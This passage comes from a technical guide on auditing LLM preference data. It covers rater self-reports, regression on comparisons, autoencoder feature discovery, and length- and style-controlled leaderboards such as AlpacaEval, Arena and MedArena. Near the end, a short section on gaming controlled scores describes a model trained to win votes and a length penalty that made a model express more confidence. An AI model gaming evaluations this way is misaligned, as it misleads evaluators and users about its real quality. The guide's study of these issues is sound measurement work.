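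However, the other weights in the table fell by between 47% and 70%, so the cause may not be specific to length. Two responses from one model are probably more alike, so participants may rate them more similarly. The weights would also fall if the analysts recalculated the standard deviation for these more similar pairs, because one standard deviation would then represent fewer extra words, even if raters valued each word as before. The requests may also have changed by that stage of the conversation. The 1.84 is better evidence than the 5.56 that length itself matters, but it is still an association, since the longer of two responses from one model may also contain more information.

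Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said they valued a quality also rewarded it more. They let the weight on each text proxy vary with the importance the participant had given to the matching quality. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in stated importance raised the weight by 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

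Most of the text proxies were poor, so these results are weak evidence that people don't know what they want. The proxy for factuality had almost no association with how factual participants thought a response was (0.01 on a standardized scale). Length did better, at 0.09. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated how factual, creative and so on other participants had found each AI model's responses. People who gave a quality more importance gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. With both measures in the same analysis, the average link was 0.85 for these perceptions and 0.00 for the text proxies.

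The link also seems specific to the quality named. In separate estimates, it was 0.93 when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with its own quality and averaged −0.06 when they mismatched them. Still, the measure describes a model's general reputation rather than the response the participant saw. It also averages many people's perceptions, which makes it less noisy than any one person's and may explain some of its advantage. A reputation for factuality may also be undeserved, so people who value factuality could be rewarding responses that only seem factual.

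Concrete requests were more informative about length. In open comments after each conversation, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. The weight a participant gave length was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in their tendency to ask for shorter answers in their other conversations. The difference was 0.68 points when the analysis used only comments from earlier conversations, which the ratings being predicted could not have prompted. A participant's relative priorities among the seven general qualities added no detectable information about the length weight.

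This analysis was exploratory, and the rules for finding requests caught only about a fifth of them. Requests also had no detectable link with the length weight in the same conversation, where one might expect the strongest link. Perhaps people's comments on one conversation reflect the particular answers they saw, and it takes repeated comments to reveal a lasting taste. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly, and adding people's concrete feedback improved this by only 0.13 percentage points.

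PRISM also asked participants how much each quality had influenced their choice of the top response. Their answers were closely associated with how strongly they thought the response had that quality (0.55), but barely associated with how much longer the response was than its competitors (0.03). If a rater says "I chose it because it was factual", an auditor learns that the response seemed factual to the rater, but not which words or formatting gave that impression. The 0.55 may be inflated, because participants rated the qualities and their influence in the same session and in similar words.

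### Which reports to use

Self-reports are useful for some purposes and misleading for others:

| Report | Reasonable use | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for one choice | Suggesting features to test | What caused that choice |
| Rating of a perceived quality | Measuring the impression a response made | Whether the response has the quality |
| General priorities | Explaining which models different groups favor | The weight on length or formatting |
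| Repeated concrete requests | Estimating how groups differ on the feature named | What one person will choose next |

Raters' failure to mention a feature is particularly poor evidence that it doesn't matter to them. Using coding rules, Chen and colleagues identified complaints about refusals or evasion from only 3% of participants, yet refusal language was among the strongest predictors of a low rating. An auditor who wants to know about a feature should name it in the question. "Would you have preferred a shorter answer?" is likely to be more useful than "How much do you value concision?" The auditor should ask after the rater has chosen, since asking about length beforehand could make length matter more.

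Auditors should also be wary of checking an individual rater's answers against weights estimated from a few ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated that people do differ in how much they reward length. If those differences follow a bell curve, roughly 9% of participants would prefer shorter responses. But when they randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated feature weights from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.02). Six conversations provide only about 20 ratings, whereas Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices per person in a much simpler task. With ordinary annotation data, it is safer to compare groups, such as raters who often ask for brevity and raters who often ask for detail.

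## Finding candidate features in existing comparisons

Comparisons that a developer has already collected can reveal candidate features that raters don't mention. The auditor turns each preference pair into a row of a table. Each feature has a column recording how much more of it response A has than response B, and a final column records which response the rater chose. Regression then estimates how well each difference predicts the choice.

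Most of the difficulty is in deciding which features to record. An auditor can list features in advance, which works well for testing a specific suspicion, or use software to look for recurring differences between responses.

### Features listed in advance

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, started from a list. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo label every response on 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities that the training was supposed to reward. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones it might reward by accident. The regression explained a reward model's scores, not the raters' choices:

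```
reward = prompt effect + sum of (weight × feature) + error
```

The prompt effect serves the same purpose as the conversation effect in the PRISM analysis. Revel and colleagues ran this regression on two reward models, a later one trained partly on HH-RLHF and an earlier one trained only on other data. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the two models helps distinguish a dataset's effect on a reward model from the model's existing tendencies. The weights can also suggest features to test on people.

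Testing a list of features can't reveal features that aren't on it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested four features on HH-RLHF (length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) and found that each had only a weak effect by itself. The categories may also be too coarse. In 73% of Revel and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so those labels couldn't explain the rater's choice.

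Hou and colleagues avoided one such problem in their study of scientific answers by measuring the number of citations separately from their diversity, which is higher when a response draws evenly on many sources. Each extra standard deviation of diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance that researchers would choose the response, while a higher citation count was associated with a lower chance. A single column for "uses citations" would have combined these opposite associations.

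### Discovering features automatically

What's In My Human Feedback, a method by Movva and colleagues, finds features without a predefined list. An embedding model first converts each response into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's shows how the two differ, but in a form that a person can't interpret.

A sparse autoencoder makes it readable. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components. Here it has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair, so it does best by learning differences that recur across many pairs. For one pair, the result might look like this:

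```
embedding(A) − embedding(B) ≈ 1.9 × [refuses] − 0.7 × [uses lists] + ...
```

A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, without using the raters' choices. They tried using more features, but the extra ones were mostly redundant and harder to interpret.

The features have no names at this stage. To name one, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model reads 300 other pairs and records which response fits the description better, or neither. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these answers correlate significantly with the feature's values, after correcting for the number of features tested. This check is fairly lenient, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is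 enough to pass. A name may capture only a small part of what activates its feature, so Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on it.

The last step is a logistic regression, which they run separately for each named feature:

```
log-odds that A wins = constant + b × feature difference
                                + c × word-count difference
```

They report the result as a gap: A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature, minus its predicted win rate when B has more. Since the order of the responses is random, the +19 points for Markdown formatting on Arena mean the more formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time and its competitor 40.5%. The −31 points for refusals mean the refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time.

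Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets:

| Dataset | Named features | Features that predict the choice | A strong association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 22 | 7 | Refuses the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Uses prose instead of lists: −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Engages with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Informs instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging: +44 |
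| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Gives concise, direct advice: +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Fulfills a harmful request: −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Uses coherent, fluent language: +43 |

The Reddit "choices" are upvotes on comments, not raters' comparisons of two responses. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, so the results provide little evidence of how raters weigh accuracy against style on such questions.

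### How far to trust the discovered features

One test is how well the features predict choices, usually measured by AUC. For a random pair that A won and a random pair that B won, AUC is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The autoencoder's features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that could use the full text, or about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of what predicts the choice must lie outside the 32 features.

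Movva and colleagues also compared the features with written explanations from 5,000 comparisons in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is good evidence that the features correspond to differences people notice, but weaker evidence that those differences drove their choices. Active features describe how the two responses differ, and someone explaining a choice will naturally mention a difference, whether or not it mattered. The comparison also ignored direction, so praise for a quality counted as a match even when the regression associated that quality with losing.

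Readable features tend to predict preferences less accurately. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared how well several methods predicted the choices of three AI judges on 27,734 pairs. An autoencoder with the same design had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66, and 18 of its 32 features passed a naming check. Features taken from a neural network trained to predict the judges' choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but no more than 6 of 32 passed. An auditor should usually choose the readable features despite their worse predictions, because it is hard to design an experiment around a feature that nobody can describe.

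A language model can also propose reasons directly. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o why the rater might have preferred the winning response in each of 18,319 Arena comparisons. They grouped the 4,469 distinct reasons it gave and kept 21 categories. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Fifty people then guessed why others had made the choices in some of these comparisons, and they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time.

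This agreement shows that the reasons are plausible, but plausible reasons can be wrong, as they were when Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings. GPT-4o was told which response had won and would probably have generated praise for the other one too. The categories are also broad. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which likewise asks a language model to propose principles from individual pairs. Across five datasets, 43 of their method's top 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the top 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the Arena preference for Markdown.

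A better way to test a discovery method is to use data whose relevant features are already known. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, generated 200 job application letters with 16 relevant features planted in them, such as years of experience. Their method has a language model describe the differences between pairs of letters, then combines the descriptions statistically. It recovered all 16 features. Asking a model to read the whole set, or samples of it, missed some features and merged others. However, the planted features were nearly independent of one another, which real features seldom are. An auditor could run the same test on AI responses and plant features that tend to occur together.

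### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for a feature is measurable if the two responses in a pair often differ on that feature, and expressed if the difference predicts which response raters choose. For example, if both responses always have lists, raters' choices can't show whether people like lists, no matter how many raters there are.

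PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features researchers can find depend on how developers generate responses. Both projects asked participants to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, which differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A regression on PRISM could therefore miss a preference about luxury travel that the same people would have expressed in Community Alignment.

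The first steps of the method need no labels, so a developer can generate a few thousand pairs, see which features vary, and change how it generates responses before paying any raters. An auditor should also report how often each feature differed between the responses, because finding no effect means little for a feature that differed in 1% of pairs.

Expressed preferences can conflict between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes were associated with winning on Reddit and Arena but with losing on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was associated with winning on Arena but was the feature most strongly associated with losing on PRISM. Different raters and instructions probably explain some of these conflicts, but the responses also differ, and a Reddit user's jokes may be funnier than an early chatbot's.

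### Quality and other things the regression leaves out

Neither Movva and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues claim that the features they studied cause raters' choices, so an auditor has to consider what else could have produced each association.

Omitted quality is the most common problem. The invented example of accurate and inaccurate answers suggests a simple way to judge how serious it could be. Let q be the share of pairs in which the response with the feature is the better one, and let a be the share in which raters choose the better response. If raters ignore the feature itself, then:

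```
gap = (2q − 1) × (2a − 1)
```

In the invented example, q was 0.7 and a was 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, the gap between win rates of 66% and 34%. If raters choose the better response 80% of the time, the 19-point gap for Markdown could arise even if formatting had no effect, provided that the more formatted response was also the better one in about 66% of pairs. This seems quite possible, since stronger models may also format more. The best remedy is to measure quality, such as by having experts check a sample of responses, and see whether the gap shrinks after accounting for it. If that is impractical, the auditor can at least report how large q would have to be to explain the whole gap.

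The missing variable can also be something about the rater. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* points out that users' hidden goals may influence both the prompts they write and the responses they favor. Someone in a hurry might ask short factual questions and choose short answers. An analyst could conclude that factual questions call for brevity, when these users would have wanted short answers to any question. Having people judge responses to prompts that others wrote removes the link between raters' goals and the prompts.

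Model identity needs a separate check because it affects many features at once. Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each of the 23 models in their larger dataset, SciArena, its own baseline. The regression also allows for models being better at some kinds of question than others. The baselines ranked the models much as SciArena's leaderboard does (a correlation of 0.92), which suggests they captured overall quality.

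The second dataset, ResearchQA, had only 169 usable comparisons, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression had no term for the model. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of being chosen, compared with a statistically insignificant decrease of 1.2 points in SciArena. Hou and colleagues suggest that the raters, procedures and responses differed. Another possible explanation is that one of the two models wrote answers that were both longer and better. Adding a variable for which model wrote response A would help test this. If the length estimate then fell sharply, much of it was probably due to the model.

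### Controlling for too much

Adding controls does not always help. If worked examples help a response win partly by making it longer, holding length fixed removes that part of their effect. Controlling for raters' impressions has the same drawback. In the lists example, holding perceived completeness fixed reduced the effect from 0.26 to 0.10 or 0.20.

When an estimate shrinks after the analyst adds a control, the control may have removed confounding or part of the feature's real effect. The analyst can't tell which from the data and has to decide using a causal diagram drawn beforehand. The prompt, the model and the order of presentation all come before the feature, so they are usually safe to control for. Length could be a confounder or a consequence, depending on the feature, so it is best to report the estimate both with and without a control for length.

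### Features that occur together

When features nearly always appear together, a regression can't tell which one matters. The standard warning is the variance inflation factor:

```
VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)
```

A feature's variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features predict. Revel and colleagues dropped features with a VIF above 5. At a VIF of 5, the other features predict 80% of the variation, and the standard error is about 2.2 times what it would be if the feature were unrelated to them. All of Hou and colleagues' features had VIFs below 2. A low VIF rules out strong overlap only with other features in the regression, not with omitted ones.

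Movva and colleagues' main regressions include one feature at a time to avoid unstable estimates, but each feature's estimate then also reflects the effects of features that accompany it. Their Reddit results suggest that something like this is happening. Concise, direct advice has a gap of +31 points, and a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote has a gap of +29. Yet detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations, a feature that sounds much like the second, has a gap of −10. These gaps can't all reflect simple preferences about detail, so the features probably also measure something their names don't describe.

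One remedy is to put the features in the same regression. Movva and colleagues did this with the ten strongest features in each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 remained significant, so most of them carry some information that the others don't, although their estimated effects may still change in size. Another remedy is to read pairs in which two candidate features point in opposite directions, such as a concise response with lists and a long response without them. If such pairs are rare, only new responses can separate the two features' effects.

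The autoencoder can also merge features before the regression begins. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few features tends to blend correlated ones, because a mixture lets it rebuild the input more accurately. The blending was worst in the smallest autoencoders, and it was worse in nested designs, which require the first few features to rebuild the input by themselves. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder is small and nested, with an inner group of eight features. Chanin and colleagues studied the internal activity of language models rather than differences between embeddings, so it is unclear how much blending occurs in Movva and colleagues' autoencoder. An auditor can check by adding features, continuing the training, and seeing whether the original features change. If they do, their original names may have described mixtures.

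### Errors in machine-made labels

Language models now label most features that are too subtle to count automatically, and their mistakes carry over into the regression. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small ones for about half. Newer models may do better, but even highly accurate models caused errors, especially when a result was close to the threshold for significance.

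Revel and colleagues had two smaller models relabel 1% of their data. The new harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were entirely uncorrelated. The weight of 0.81 on eloquence therefore depends heavily on how GPT-4 Turbo labels eloquence.

Errors in a control variable are easier to overlook. In the invented example, controlling for accuracy removes the whole 32-point gap between longer and shorter answers if the accuracy labels are perfect. If the labels are right only 80% of the time, 22 points remain. An analyst might then report that length matters "even after controlling for accuracy", although the raters ignored length.

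The basic remedy is to have people label a random sample and to check the labeling model's errors separately for winning and losing responses. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the mixed data also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When the goal is to find candidate features, missing a real one may be the worse mistake, because a later experiment can rule out a false candidate but won't test a feature that was never selected. The analyst should also choose the labeling model and prompt before seeing any results. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among models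 and a few paraphrased prompts.

### Many tests and repeated raters

The seven datasets yielded 160 named features. If none of them were associated with the choices, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about eight false positives. Movva and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. On Arena, with 22 features, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0023.

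This doesn't correct the largest estimates, which tend to be too large because picking the strongest results favors those inflated by chance. It is safer to choose candidate features in one half of the data and estimate their effects in the other. Splitting the data is essential when the discovery method uses the human choices, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' does. The autoencoder has an advantage here because its features can't overfit to chance patterns in those choices.

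Standard errors also come out too small if the analyst treats comparisons by the same person as independent. For a simple win rate, the variance grows by this factor:

```
1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same rater. Suppose 100 people each make 100 comparisons, and ρ is 0.05 because some people like long answers more than others do. The factor is 5.95, so the 10,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. A large increase in the standard error after grouping the data by rater is a sign of this problem. The usual remedy is to resample whole raters instead of single comparisons when calculating uncertainty, and to do the same for prompts that appear many times.

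Researchers can also estimate how much people differ when the same raters judge several comparisons. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave each rater a separate weight for every feature. The average weight on prose instead of lists was −0.37, but the standard deviation across raters was 0.42, by far the largest for any feature. They estimate that 18% of the raters prefer prose. An experiment on this feature should therefore recruit enough people to measure the disagreement as well as the average.

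### Choosing what to test next

Auditors should consider how often a feature is relevant, as well as the size of its gap, when choosing which candidates to test. On Arena, refusals have a larger gap than Markdown but are relevant in only 16% of pairs, compared with 45% for Markdown. Multiplying each gap by its frequency gives 5.0 points for refusals and 8.6 for Markdown, so Markdown may account for more of the labels overall. Rare features are still worth testing if rewarding them would be dangerous. Plausible candidates that couldn't be measured in the dataset are also worth testing, but the auditor will have to create new responses for them.

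## Comparing models with length and style held fixed

Evaluators can also use regression on existing comparisons to rank the models that wrote the responses. In the earlier causal diagram, the model was a confounder. If the question is which of two models people prefer, the model becomes the cause and length becomes a mediator, since a model may win partly by writing more. An evaluator who thinks length shouldn't count can try to estimate how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its competitor's. This is a controlled direct effect, with the length difference set to zero.

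The best-known estimate of this kind comes from AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark. A model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's creators didn't control for length at first, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data the creators analyzed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score just by making its answers longer.

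### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression that has three terms:

```
log-odds that the model beats the baseline =
      θ                                                       (model)
    + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)    (length)
    + ψ × γ                                                   (instruction)
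```

Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, and φ is how strongly the judge's preference depends on length. Each instruction has its own γ, which reflects how difficult that instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much the model's advantage depends on that difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less and less effect. It equals 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two standard deviations, and never more than 1.

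Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard, of which there were more than 120. They then estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Finally, they set the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears:

```
length-controlled win rate =
      average over instructions of 1 / (1 + exp(-(θ + ψ × γ)))
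```

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, or a 55% chance. Without the length term, they are −0.4, or a 40% chance. The model wins most of its comparisons when its answers are this much longer, but would be expected to lose most of them at equal length. The 40% is a prediction from the fitted formula and hasn't been tested by shortening the answers.

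To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
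| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and quite well for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the win-rate gap between the two instructions only shrank from 13.8 points to 12.2, although it shrank more in relative terms because the controlled win rates were higher. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

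All of these preferences came from an automated judge, so they don't show how much people care about length. Hou and colleagues found that researchers and automated judges can differ a good deal.

### Style control on human votes

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a Bradley–Terry regression with four added style features, which were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements:

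```
log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B
                     + sum of (style weight × style difference)

style difference = (feature in A − feature in B)
                 / (feature in A + feature in B), then standardized
```

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative to the size of the answers. A 20-token difference is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) but trivial between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02).

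LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of style features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length weight of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, a response with a one-standard-deviation lead in length wins about 56% of the time. The weight on lists falls by 72% when the regression includes length, presumably because responses with more lists tend to be longer.

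For an audit, these weights are more useful than the rankings. The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, which removes some of the confounding by model identity. This may help explain why formatting matters so little here, whereas Movva and colleagues found a 19-point gap for Markdown on Arena. They controlled for word count but not for which model wrote the response. They also measured formatting differently and excluded some kinds of prompt, so model identity may not be the whole explanation.

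Style control changed some models' rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. How far a model moves depends on both the weights given to style features and how unusual the model's style is.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression, with a language model classifying the tone of each response. Very positive responses had beaten neutral ones in 63.7% of comparisons, but cheerfulness may not have been the cause. Very negative responses also beat mildly negative ones 64.8% of the time. LMArena's example of a very negative response correctly but bluntly tells a user that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while its example of a mildly negative one gets a riddle wrong. If such cases are common, part of the apparent effect of tone is an effect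 of accuracy.

The site, now called Arena, still uses this approach. According to its *FAQ*, it controls for style by adding style features to the Bradley–Terry model. It publishes text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the uncontrolled search ranking became the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Style weights estimated on one kind of task may therefore not apply to another.

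In May 2026, Arena also began correcting for a bias toward the response on the left in some of its votes. A model doesn't affect which side its response appears on, so this correction shouldn't remove any real quality. Correcting for length could, because a model determines the length of its response along with the content.

### Clinicians' choices in MedArena

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar regression on 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who had compared answers to their own medical questions. The style features were length, headers, lists, bold text and whether the response had citations.

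The preferred responses were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. In the regression, however, the weight on length was 0.118 and wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.073 to 0.322, so the clinicians could respond to length as much as Arena's users did, or not at all. The data therefore don't justify Wu and colleagues' conclusion that length contributes little to clinicians' judgments once other factors are controlled for.

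Bold text had a weight of 0.631 and lists had a weight of −0.399. Between equally strong models, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text corresponds to a win rate of about 65%, and the same lead in lists to about 40%. It would be surprising if clinicians liked bold text this much and disliked lists, and the counting method may partly explain these weights. Wu and colleagues counted a list item wherever a hyphen or asterisk came before a space. Bold text in Markdown ends with two asterisks, often followed by a space, so this rule would count many bold phrases as list items. It would also miss numbered lists. Either weight is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

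Ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that style doesn't drive the rankings. Style control still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating by 50 points, from 882 to 932, although both figures have margins of error of around 60 points. The correlation is also weak evidence about whether style affects people's choices. If every model used bold text equally often, bold text could determine the outcome of many comparisons without changing the ranking.

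### When models never write at the same length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both responses were the same length. Some models may produce hardly any pairs of equal length, which violates the positivity assumption, but the regression will still give an estimate.

Suppose a model's answers are so much longer than the baseline's that tanh is close to 1 for every instruction. The length term is then simply φ, and the data determine only the sum θ + φ. If the raw win rate is 55%, the sum is about 0.2, and all of these combinations fit equally well:

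| θ | φ | Raw win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 55% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 55% | 65% |

More comparisons of the same kind can't show which row is right. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty for large values of φ, which would push the estimate toward the middle row, where length has no effect. The software would then report 55% because of the penalty, even though there is no evidence that length is irrelevant.

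Some models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard wrote answers that differed greatly in length from the baseline's. Falcon-7B-Instruct's answers were on average less than a quarter as long, so its length-controlled win rate of 4.0% is an estimate for answers more than four times as long as it typically wrote. The formula has to extrapolate this estimate from whatever longer answers the model produced.

Arena's regression is less vulnerable because all the models share one length weight. If a model always writes long answers, comparisons between other models can still help estimate the effect of length. But the regression assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model, which seems doubtful when one model uses the space for examples and another repeats itself.

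The lack of overlap is easier to see with a simpler method that averages two win rates, one for the instructions where the model's answer is longer and one for those where it is shorter. If the model's answer is shorter on only 10 of the 805 instructions, half of the final score depends on those 10, and their win rate has a standard error of about 16 points. Whatever the method, an auditor should report how many pairs are close in length (within 10%, for example) and the win rate in those pairs. If there are almost none, it is better not to report a length-controlled figure.

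### When length carries information

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted influence on the judge and correct for it. But longer answers may win because of what the extra words contain, and the correction can then remove credit for real quality.

Suppose raters care only about how many useful points an answer makes, and each extra point adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. Each point takes about 100 words. A model that typically makes two more points than its competitor has log-odds of 1.0 and wins 73% of the time. In a regression that includes length but not the number of points, each extra 100 words would appear to add 0.5 to the log-odds. Setting the length difference to zero would then reduce the model's estimated win rate to 50%, even though raters gave it no credit for length.

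LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting for example that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The problem may matter in medicine too. Clinicians on MedArena gave a written reason for 153 of their preferences, and about a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, which usually take more words.

The evaluator can correct for this by measuring useful content, adding it to the regression, and then setting only the length difference to zero. The content difference should stay as it was, because it is the quality that the evaluator wants to compare. In the example, this method would give the right answer of 73%, provided that the number of words per point varied enough for the regression to separate length from content. If every point took exactly 100 words, the evaluator would need new responses to separate the two.

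Even then, the estimate doesn't show whether a model would shorten its answers by cutting repetition or useful points. A developer who wants to impose a word limit should therefore have the model write under that limit and compare the results, since those are the answers users would see.

### Gaming a controlled score

Removing the reward for length can create other ways to raise a score. To test one, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The truncated answers mostly lost, so the raw win rate was only 3.7%. Without the penalty on φ, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Nearly all the answers left at full length were good, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the truncated answers would have done well at full length. The penalty reduced the length-controlled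 win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

Controls also cover only the features that someone thought to include. LMArena's style control already covered length and formatting, but when LMArena added tone and emoji to it, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that this version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. A developer who trains a model to win votes doesn't need to know which features it uses, and the evaluator may not know either. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar substitution in training, where a penalty on length made a model express more confidence.

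### What agreement with another leaderboard shows

The main evidence for length-controlled AlpacaEval is that its rankings agree more closely with Chatbot Arena's than the uncontrolled version's do. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If there were no ties, the typical difference between a model's ranks on the two leaderboards fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement could be partly chance, since the p-value for the difference between the correlations was 0.07.

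This supports using the corrected score as an inexpensive way to predict how a model would rank on Arena, but it doesn't show that the correction isolates quality from length. Dubois and colleagues published their comparison before Arena introduced style control, so the human rankings they tried to match included whatever effect length had on voters. One plausible explanation for the better agreement is that length increased a response's chance of winning more with the automated judge than with people, and the correction removed much of the excess, in which case people could still favor longer responses quite strongly.

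Two leaderboards can also agree because they share a bias. If both reward confident errors, correcting one for length could bring their rankings closer without making either more accurate. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and note that its users may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to check, such as factuality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found a similar problem with automated judges, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

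To validate the correction as a causal estimate, an evaluator would need to use it to predict how often a model wins at equal length, then produce equal-length responses and have people compare them. In 2024, LMSYS wrote that it hoped to run randomized trials on the effects of length and Markdown.

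## Editing responses to change one feature

When existing comparisons can't isolate a feature's effect, an auditor has to make new responses. Ideally, the auditor would use a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of a response and leaves everything else the same. Real edits nearly always change something else too, so most of the work is finding those off-target changes and either removing them or making them cancel out.

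### Ways to make an edited response

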